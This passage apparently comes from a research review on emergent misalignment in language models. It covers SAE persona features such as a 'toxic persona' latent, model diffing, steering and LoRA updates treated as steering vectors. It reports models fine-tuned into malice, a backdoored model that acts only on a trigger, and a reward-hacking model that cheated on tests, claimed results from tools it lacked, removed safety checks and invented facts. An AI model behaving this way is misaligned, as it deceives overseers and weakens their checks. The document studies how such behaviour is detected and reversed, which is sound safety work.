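The best ranking depended on the trait. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, the most reliable ranking came from a modified influence function that estimates each example's effect on a trait direction instead of on a particular answer. For sycophancy in the same model, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and did best of all the methods on biased opinions and bad medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answers helps pick out the examples that would make it more so.

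They also tried filtering an ordinary dataset, OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% with the lowest raw projections gave the same ability score and a malice score of 0.8. Some of the reduction probably came from using less data, since malice rose with the amount of data. All these malice scores are very low, so the result is better evidence that the model needed little data to reach this ability score than that filtering prevents serious misalignment.

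### Training on web pages that activate misalignment features

This test is harder with web documents, because nobody wrote them to be harmful training data. Vetter and colleagues took equal numbers of web documents from 24 topics and, for each of 23 features, ranked them by the feature's mean activation over a document's tokens. They then fine-tuned the corresponding model on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. Training made the feature more active, as expected, in 21 of the 23 cases, and in 8 of them it was among the 200 features that rose most.

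Training on the raw documents mostly didn't produce the behaviour. The models often wrote something like a web page instead of answering the question. Vetter and colleagues then prepared better data for three of the features. From the top 50,000 documents for each feature, they kept well-written ones that a language model rated as promoting harmful behaviour. They had a model write a fitting question for each document and chose the best 1,000 pairs. They trained on two versions of these pairs. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed leftovers such as menus and adverts but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

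The table shows the results for two of the models at the highest learning rate, along with controls that started from random documents. Both percentages are shares of all answers.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned / incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, cleaned up | 2.3% / 73.3% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Random documents | 3.8% / 66.3% | 1.7% / 37.1% |
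| New answers based on selected documents | 6.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| New answers based on random documents | 3.8% / 9.2% | 4.0% / 8.8% |

The same two models had misalignment rates of 17 to 35% after training on deliberately harmful advice, so even the most successful version had a fairly weak effect.

The low rates for human-written documents are partly due to incoherent answers. Among coherent answers, about 9% of Gemma 2's were misaligned after training on the selected documents, compared with about 11% after training on random ones. For Gemma 3, the figures were about 7% and 3%. The selected documents therefore did not consistently cause more misalignment than random ones.

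With newly written answers, the selection did make a difference. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with selected documents as with random ones. Vetter and colleagues attribute this to the content found using the features. But a language model had also chosen the selected documents, though not the random ones, for their harmfulness. The comparison can't separate the two effects, and the language model alone might have found equally effective documents.

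High activation may have predicted so little because a story about a villain strongly activates a villainy feature, but training on it may only make the model better at writing such stories. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning works by making the assistant take on a persona the model has already learned. If so, a document's effect depends on whether the assistant appears to be speaking in it, which the document's mean activation doesn't measure.

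The phrasing of model-written text may still matter more than the question-and-answer format. The Stack Exchange experiment described earlier is evidence against this, since human-written answers caused some misalignment. A more direct test would be to train a model on answers that people write based on the villain stories.

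## Before-and-after comparisons: persona features in misaligned models

Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents using misalignment features, which they found with a method that Wang and colleagues had developed for GPT-4o. Researchers usually call this before-and-after comparison of SAE latents "model diffing."

### The search in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, because they expected the important features to form during pretraining. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 can be active on any one token. They then applied the SAE to the chat model in six steps.

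1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system prompt.
2. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen. To get one stable ranking, they averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different subjects and one on insecure code.
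3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents in turn, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer, and had a judge model grade the answers.
4. They took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tested each at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent they kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
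5. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and checked that steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
6. They read the web pages and chat logs that activated each of the ten most, and gave each a name.

The first two steps take little compute and the third takes much more, so only about one latent in 2,000 got a steering test. The ranking is a rough filter, since none of the nine latents that rose most made the final ten. Wang and colleagues number each latent by its rank, and the final ten are #10, #31, #55, #89, #249, #269, #274, #340, #401 and #573.

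### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime pilots joking about the houses they shot at. In chat logs, it is also active on text that users flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training.

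The latent is more active on persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, than on jailbreaks that use other tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. A random persona jailbreak has a higher peak activation than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. It has a higher peak activation than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. This is why Wang and colleagues think the latent represents a character and not just offensive language.

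Steering the original GPT-4o towards the latent made it answer like a comically evil villain. For example, its answer to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over the lives of all people. Steering the misaligned models away from the latent reduced their misalignment.

Six of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for understatement. The latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent leads the model to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, whereas the latent for satirical reported speech does cause factual errors. Different training data also raise different latents. Obviously wrong advice raised two of the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong advice raised the one for understatement. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of bad behaviours as any single latent produced,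 so it is a simplification to speak of a single "misaligned persona", even in GPT-4o.

Some evidence for the persona account doesn't depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues also took a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that had been trained without safety data, and trained it further by rewarding it for insecure code. Afterwards, its written reasoning about unrelated questions sometimes included a plan to answer as a "bad boy persona". Before this training, the reasoning usually included a reminder that it was ChatGPT.

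The rise in latent #10 separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the synthetic advice and code datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranking that identified latent #10 was based on nine of those misaligned models. For the best latents, a single prompt was often enough to tell the two groups apart.

### Early warnings

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the latent could reveal misalignment that sampled answers don't show. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were incorrect for insecure code, and at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. In both cases, the toxic persona latent's activation had already clearly risen at 5%, when the models gave no misaligned answers.

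The warning appears at a smaller proportion of bad data than misalignment does, not at an earlier time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the one trained on 5% bad data did not later become misaligned. A developer can infer from a raised latent that the data contain something that would cause misalignment in a larger proportion. This is useful to know, but a direct test of the trained task may also reveal it, since the models trained on the code mixtures started to write more insecure code before any broader misbehaviour appeared.

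A more convincing case involves reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by editing or skipping the tests. The model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, it more often claimed to have results from tools it couldn't use, removed safety checks to finish a task, and made up facts about events after its training.

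The latent was not a good guide to the kind of problem the model had. Steering towards it raised the scores for sabotage and invented facts but not for lying about tools. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on the cheating model, they found separate latents for deception and for descriptions of crimes. Steering towards the deception latent strongly raised the score for lying about tools, and steering towards the crime latent raised the sabotage score the most.

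The toxic persona latent also misses some misaligned answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written maths, code and general questions produced misaligned answers within 5 to 10 training steps, but only along with many incoherent ones, and the latent was hardly active. Good and bad human data had similar effects. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is probably a different phenomenon, in which a model trained on text unlike its own starts to produce garbled answers, some of which a judge counts as malicious. If they're right, the latent's low activation was correct. Either way, the latent tracks only one cause of bad answers, so it can't be used to detect them in general.

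All these tests used a latent the researchers had found with prompts chosen to reveal misalignment. Someone auditing a new model may have no such prompts, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so anyone reading the top 100 descriptions would have seen all four. But two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor would also have to recognise the important latents by their descriptions, because a steering test needs some measure of the bad behaviour.

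### Reversing the misalignment

Emergent misalignment was easy to train away. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers, in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, its misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the rate was 0.5%. Thirty-five batches of four make 140 examples, although the paper also gives totals of 120 and 200.

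On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined during retraining, but some were still above their normal level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent fell but stayed above its starting level. Unrelated good data may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave some of what the earlier fine-tuning taught. Judged by the main misalignment score alone, the model would have seemed almost back to normal, so the latent added useful information.

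Fine-tuning on bad advice lowers the activation of some latents and raises that of others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Many of the latents that could restore good behaviour through steering are active on explanations, practical advice and answers in question-and-answer text. The latent that fell most is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and the web pages that activate it most strongly sound much like ChatGPT usually does. Steering towards this latent brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Steering with any of the other restoring latents increased incoherence.

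Steering the original model away from these latents mostly did not make it malicious. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the misaligned persona latents as actively causing misalignment. This fits Nadaf's finding that the extracted persona structure overlaps with the direction for the assistant's usual role. Becoming misaligned seems to involve both leaving that role and taking up a worse one, and leaving it isn't enough by itself.

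### Replication in four open models

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights or the SAE, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly. Vetter and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs published by other teams. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They then compared the results with benignly fine-tuned models to exclude most of the changes that any training on these subjects would cause, such as more activity in latents for medical vocabulary.

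Of the 200 features that rose most in each model, most were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like the layout of a conversation or particular words. Among alignment-related features, the same themes appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusing, handling a crisis, showing empathy and being an assistant fell.

Vetter and colleagues steered with only about 30 features per model. They chose features that sounded relevant from short descriptions, many of them written by a language model. They tested each feature at several strengths and recorded the highest misalignment rate among the strengths that gave at most 10% incoherent answers. Each rate is a share of 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions.

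| Model | Candidates tested | Candidates that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) worked. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature for prompts that push the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. This feature is similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona. Adding it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, though the model sometimes noted that the plans were hypothetical. In the two Gemma models, but not in Llama or Qwen, steering produced more misalignment than any fine-tuning run.

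The random control was strict because Vetter and colleagues drew its 50 features per model at random from the same 200 that had risen most during harmful fine-tuning. The random features' best rates averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3% for the chosen candidates. A large rise is therefore not enough to make a feature cause misalignment. But the control did not include Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

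Another team had searched the same Llama and Qwen models with a different selection method. Three of the four Llama features that worked here, and one of the five in Qwen, were also on that team's list. This overlap suggests that the features don't depend much on the details of the search, although both teams were limited to the same SAE features.

### Features that induce misalignment and features that suppress it

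Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model often fails to make it aligned, even when adding that feature to an aligned model makes it misaligned. The table shows four of the features that Vetter and colleagues tested in both directions. The last three columns give each fine-tuned model's misalignment rate before and after steering away from the feature.

| Feature | Rate induced in the aligned model | Medical | Legal | Security |
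|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% → 5.4% | 25.4% → 16.3% | 27.1% → 6.3% |
| Gemma 3: AI and space colonisation | 4.4% | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2: villainous declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |
| Gemma 2: moralising about gender | 35.0% | 27.5% → 11.7% | 16.7% → 14.6% | 18.8% → 9.6% |

The two Gemma 2 features cause misalignment about equally well, but only the first can remove it. In Gemma 3, a feature for science-fiction scenarios barely causes misalignment but suppresses it better than the jailbreak persona in two of the three models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works when the feature matches what drives the misalignment in that particular model. Strengthening features whose activation had fallen during training also reduced misalignment. For example, strengthening a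 Llama feature for statements about being an assistant lowered the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. The evidence for suppression is weaker than for causing misalignment, because Vetter and colleagues used random features as a control only for the latter.

Results from other methods differ on whether misalignment is easier to induce or to suppress. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary learned from the activations of both models together, which can represent features that a dictionary trained on the original model lacks. Its main misalignment latent strongly induced misalignment in the original model but was less effective at suppressing it in the fine-tuned one. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the reverse for directions computed without a dictionary. Subtracting them from four fine-tuned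 models reduced the unwanted behaviour by 21 to 51 points, while adding them to the original models had little or no effect.

These studies used different models, measures and steering strengths, so their disagreement may not mean much. Still, a feature that can induce misalignment but not suppress it may represent a different kind of malice from the fine-tuned model's.

### Choosing which features to test

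The size of a feature's rise did not predict how much misalignment it induced when used for steering in any of the four open models. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most on all three datasets, but it induced only 10.4% misalignment. The feature for moralising about gender ranked between 32nd and 166th and induced 35%. Steering with every feature is impractical, so the strongest ones may go untested.

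Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose a ranking that comes closer to measuring cause. It estimates how much less likely a misaligned answer would become if one latent's direction returned to its usual level. For a prompt token with activation *a* and a latent with direction *d*, the score is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

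where *ā* is the average activation over many prompts and *g* is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to *a*. The first factor shows whether the direction could make the answer more likely, and the second whether it is unusually active on this prompt.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of movement along *d*, so g · d = −0.5, and the activation is 2 units above average along *d*. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1. A second latent that is just as active but has no effect on the loss would score zero, although a ranking by activation alone would rank the two equally. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the change, which isn't always true.

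For each prompt, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take one misaligned and one acceptable answer from the same model and subtract the two scores, so they don't need a second model. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. More of the 100 highest-scoring latents could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the 100 that had risen most, and their average effect was larger. The method needs misaligned answers, so it can't find behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

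They then applied the comparison to a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It activates on heated political argument, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and unwanted endorsement by 40. This makes it hard to infer a specific cause from a feature, because a latent that makes a model provocative in general will raise scores on many tests of bad behaviour, whatever the model learned in training.

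Selection by description has a different weakness, in that it can miss a causal feature with an unremarkable label. In the random control, the average misalignment induced by each feature, summed over 50 random features per model, comes to about 3 percentage points in Gemma 2, 3 in Llama and 10 in Qwen, so at most one of the 150 can have induced as much as 10% misalignment. Selection therefore probably missed few strong features among the 200 that rose most in these three models. But the cut-off at 200 may be too strict. In GPT-4o, six of the ten strongest latents ranked below 200th, although its dictionary was much larger.

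### Whether training used the feature

Steering experiments show that a feature can control misalignment. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning causes misalignment through such features. In their account, strengthening a malicious persona learned in pretraining lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the persona's other behaviors. As evidence, they show that steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowers its loss on the bad-advice datasets.

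That makes the account plausible, but the same results could occur even if the feature's rise during fine-tuning explained little of the misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature's activation by 0.5, but steering has to raise it by 5 to produce as many misaligned answers as the fine-tuned model gives. The feature would still rise in every misaligned model and produce misalignment when steered. Both teams chose the highest steering strength that left the text coherent, which can't rule this out. A more direct test would be to raise the activation by exactly the amount measured after fine-tuning and see how much misalignment results.

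Suppression is better evidence because it acts on the fine-tuned model. But strengthening the assistant features also removes misalignment, so an intervention can work without reversing the change that training made. To find out whether a feature is necessary for training to cause misalignment, researchers have to suppress it *during* fine-tuning, as experiments that penalize chosen features do, and check whether the model still becomes misaligned.

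Wang and colleagues also point out that emergent misalignment is an easy case for this kind of search. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a judge model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes inside the model. A developer's full training process teaches many things at once, so the latents that rise most would reflect all of them, and a small harmful change could rank low.

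## Analyses of weight updates: when fine-tuning acts like a steering vector

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning shows how they changed, but not the weight change that caused it. With LoRA, the weight change is simple enough to analyse directly. In some cases it acts almost like a steering vector, adding nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the input. That would help to explain why fine-tuning on medical data affects answers on other topics.

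### How a rank-1 update can add a constant vector

A rank-1 adapter consists of two vectors, *a* and *b*. It changes the output of a layer with weight matrix *W* from Wx to

W′x = Wx + s(a · x)b,

where *x* is the layer's input and *s* the fixed scale. The adapter can only ever add a multiple of *b*, and the input determines how large a multiple. If a · x is close to the same number *c* for every input, the adapter adds roughly the constant vector scb, which is the same operation as steering.

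This can happen when a layer's inputs have a large component in common. As a toy case, suppose the first number in every input is 10, and the second is 1 for medical questions and 0 for cooking questions. Let s = 1, and let *b* be the malice direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Adapter | *a* | a · x for a medical question, (10, 1) | a · x for a cooking question, (10, 0) | Added to the cooking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
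| Constant | (0.2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Conditional | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | nothing |

If the training data contain only medical questions, the two adapters have the same loss, since both add (1.2, 1.6) to every example. But training is much more likely to find something close to the constant one. The gradient of the loss with respect to *a* is

s(g · b)x,

where *g* is the gradient at the layer's output. Each training step therefore moves *a* along the input. Starting from zero, *a* becomes a multiple of (10, 1), such as (0.2, 0.02). This gives 2.02 on medical questions and 2 on cooking questions, so the adapter makes the model almost as malicious about cooking as about medicine.

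A higher-rank adapter adds a sum of several vectors, each scaled by its own function of the input. This sum could vary considerably between inputs, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

### Replacing a trained adapter with one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, made this measurement. Out-of-context reasoning means that a model draws conclusions from its training examples that none of them states. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks of this kind:

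- The model always chooses the risky (or the safe) option in invented scenarios that don't label the options. The test is whether it describes itself as risky or safe.
- It makes risky choices only when a trigger is present. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.
- It learns the distances and directions between real cities and a "City 12345". The test is whether it can name the hidden city.
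- It predicts the outputs of a function with a random name. The test is whether it can describe the function.

The experiments used rank-64 adapters, either in every layer or in only one, and one was often enough. On the risk task, an adapter in layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. On the city and function tasks, a single adapter could pass the test, while adapters in every layer failed it almost completely, probably because they overfitted more.

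They then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On the three tasks for which they report this, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. So although the adapter had rank 64, it used essentially one direction, even on the unrelated passage. However, the cosine ignores length, and they also ignored its sign, so this result alone doesn't show that the adapter adds the same vector at every token. It could add a large vector at one token and almost nothing at another.

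A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. When Wang, Engels and colleagues averaged the adapter's outputs into one vector, it matched the adapter in early layers on the function task, but overall the results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors they trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on every task except the backdoor. For the city and function tasks, though, they added the constant vector only at the tokens of the code name, and a model would need some way to apply that condition itself.

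The backdoor result shows that a constant vector doesn't have to produce constant behaviour. With the same vector added at the last token of every prompt, the model still made risky choices only when the trigger was present. A tentative explanation is that the vector changes the last token's query in attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The changed query may find a match only in prompts that contain the trigger. Restoring the original attention queries at the last token stopped the backdoor from working. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report the backdoor, which was a harder test, so the experiment leaves open whether a fixed vector can teach that.

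A trained vector may also be hard to recognise. For the function task, runs with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. These vectors also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between activations on the function's real description and on its code name. Several directions can evidently have the same effect on behaviour. An auditor who checks only whether fine-tuning moved a model along a known trait direction could therefore miss a change along another direction that produces the same behaviour.

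### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a roughly constant vector, that vector should also appear when the model reads text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a vector in 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

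Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They inserted these averaged differences into a prompt that makes the model name words related to a vector. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training topic. The model trained on number sequences produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added the differences to the fine-tuned models as steering vectors. When steered this way, the model trained on number sequences put a cat-themed coffee into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

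An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess what each model had been trained on. It identified at least the general aim for 91% of the models when it had the clues and could ask five questions, compared with 39% when it had no clues but could ask 50. For the models trained on bad advice, the clues alone reliably revealed the harmful data or abnormal behaviour in three of six cases.

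The constant part of the change may mostly represent the topic of the training data. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". An auditor could learn from these words that someone trained the model on investment advice, but not whether the same vector causes its malicious answers about other subjects.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this on models trained on false facts by replacing only the component of the activations along the trace with the original model's component. The loss on the training data rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two, so the trace had been making them worse at predicting it. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the component along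 other directions was also disruptive, so its result on web text is hard to interpret.

Minder and colleagues try to weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. The toy adapter above shows why this could work. Suppose the medical examples push *a* by (10, 1), and cooking examples with normal answers push it by (−10, 0). The sum is (0, 1), which affects only medical questions. Adding one web document for every ten training documents weakened the traces a great deal. With equal amounts, the investigator's average grade was never above 2 out of 5. Mixing also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, most noticeably in a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues didn't test whether mixing removes emergent misalignment.

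The traces seem specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left faint traces or none, and training on one professional domain left traces of intermediate strength. Methods that work well on these 33 models may therefore do much worse on models from a developer's usual training process.

### Whether different datasets lead to the same direction

According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter, and Soligo and colleagues then found similar misalignment directions in models with different fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's vector changes direction.

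Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To detect a change of course, they compared the adapter vector *v* with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ).

This measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. It rose suddenly around step 200 of the first phase but showed no similar spike in the later phases, even though the model became aligned again after about 40 safe examples. A turn in the vector is therefore not a reliable sign that behaviour is changing. The fast recovery was also misleading, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. It largely disappeared once the answers had similar lengths.

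The evidence that different datasets converge on one direction is mixed. Nadaf compared the activation shifts in three of Turner and colleagues' published models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After removing a component common to all the shifts, Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Random adapters of the same size scored 0.11, but they weren't trained on anything. Three adapters trained on harmless advice would be a better comparison, since the shift might partly reflect learning to give short, confident advice.

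Drake and Eberstadt found much less in common. They computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment from each of four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. They then whitened the space, rescaling it so that ordinary activations vary equally in all directions. Without this step, two directions can look similar just because both contain a component that varies a lot in any text. The directions for finance and sport had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The largest whitened cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, and the other five pairs were at or below 0.12. By comparison, directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

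Ablation experiments support this more cautious result. Drake and Eberstadt tested a model that gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in a band of layers reduced this to about 10%, while ablating a random direction or the direction from insecure code did not. The models may share part of a misalignment representation, as the overlap between persona subspaces also suggests, but ablating a direction from one dataset won't necessarily reduce the misalignment caused by another.

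### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

To learn a narrow lesson, the model must learn to give bad advice and to do so only about medicine, but training on purely medical data doesn't reward the second part. The conditional adapter in the toy example also needs an *a* of length 2, while the constant one needs only 0.2, because the difference between topics is small compared with what all inputs share, and training tends to find small changes before large ones.

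Soligo and colleagues argued for a similar view in 2026. According to Drake and Eberstadt, they described broad misalignment as the lower-loss, more stable solution. If so, broad misalignment is the default, and a developer who wants a narrow effect has to add something to the training to produce it.

The size of the weight change alone doesn't explain the preference, though. If training favoured the broad solution only because it needs a smaller change, penalising large weight changes should encourage it. Drake and Eberstadt tried this with full fine-tuning on insecure code. Misaligned answers made up 0.6 to 1.1% of the total at the three penalty strengths they used, compared with 0.1% without a penalty. The penalty did restrict training, since the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. They ran each setting only once, but the broad misbehaviour didn't replace the narrow skill when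 the penalty suppressed that skill.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt provide the strongest evidence against treating all fine-tuning as steering. When Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, the misalignment rate was 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, and this gap persisted across four training runs per method.

Within LoRA, broad misalignment fell as capacity increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Some of this decline occurred because higher-rank models answered ordinary questions with code, which can't count as misaligned prose. But among coherent prose answers, the rate still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%.

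The activations changed in a similar way. The cosine between their overall shift and the persona direction was 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the activations had moved slightly away from the persona. The insecure code doesn't seem to cause this reversal, because full fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect. Averaged over four runs, the cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. The positive shift under LoRA does depend on the data, since it was close to zero for secure code.

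They argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill properly, so it strengthens an existing persona that happens to write insecure code, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a solution specific to the task. This fits the rank-1 formula, since an adapter that can add only one vector per weight matrix has few ways to vary its effect across inputs. Full fine-tuning also showed no misaligned stage during training. At most 0.75% of answers were misaligned at any checkpoint they tested, even early on, when the model still answered mostly in prose.

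This explanation doesn't cover every result. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank, so a low rank alone isn't enough to cause misalignment. Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent it, either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, and full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some datasets lie closer to broad misalignment inside a given model, so that even a high-capacity method reaches it. They offer this as a hypothesis for GPT-4o, whose internal distances they can't measure.

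They also steered a model towards the persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. The trained model showed no more broad misalignment than a control steered in a random direction. They conclude that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the weight update and isn't just a shift along one direction. The experiment is weak evidence for this because they ran it once, on the 7B model, where even LoRA training on insecure code produces little misalignment. Adding the vector during training may also remove the training pressure to learn it, which is the idea behind preventative steering.

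### How much of the change one direction explains

The steering-vector description works best for a low-rank adapter trained on examples with one theme. The evidence is strongest for simple lessons such as "choose the safe option", where researchers have replaced the adapter with a vector and got the same behaviour. The description works less well when the training data are varied, because a vector that is always present raises the loss on unrelated examples.

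A single direction seems to explain part of emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of the answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. LoRA training on insecure code gave a similar rate of 3.4%, although Drake and Eberstadt chose the steering strength to produce a clear effect.

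Nadaf tested the opposite intervention on a more strongly misaligned model. Removing the persona subspace from the activations while the model generated its answers removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%), and removing a random subspace had no effect. If the model's LoRA training had only shifted activations within the persona subspace, the intervention should have removed nearly all the misalignment. The remaining misalignment may come from changes outside the subspace, or later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

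Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice acts least like a steering vector. Drake and Eberstadt split that update into components and measured misalignment as they added them back, starting with the largest. Misalignment rose steadily with the number of components instead of appearing with the first few. Ablating the persona direction halved the misalignment, so that direction is still involved, but the update as a whole is not a steering vector.

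A useful next test would apply the replacement method of Wang, Engels and colleagues to a misaligned adapter. Researchers would replace the adapter's output with its average over ordinary text and compare misalignment rates with and without the replacement. They would also need to check whether the average vector produces the narrow bad advice as reliably as the adapter does. If the vector causes only the broad misbehaviour, the adapter must contain a separate, conditional part for the trained task.

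### Whether later training undoes a steering edit

Developers can also write steering into the weights on purpose, so that it works without any intervention while the model runs. This isn't possible for every kind of steering. A weight matrix without an offset multiplies its input, so doubling the input doubles what it adds, and it can't add an exactly constant vector. Ablation is different because it is itself a multiplication. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used the edit

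W′ = W − k d(dᵀW),

where *d* is a unit direction and *k* is between 0 and 1. With k = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along *d*. Changing the minus to a plus amplifies the direction instead.

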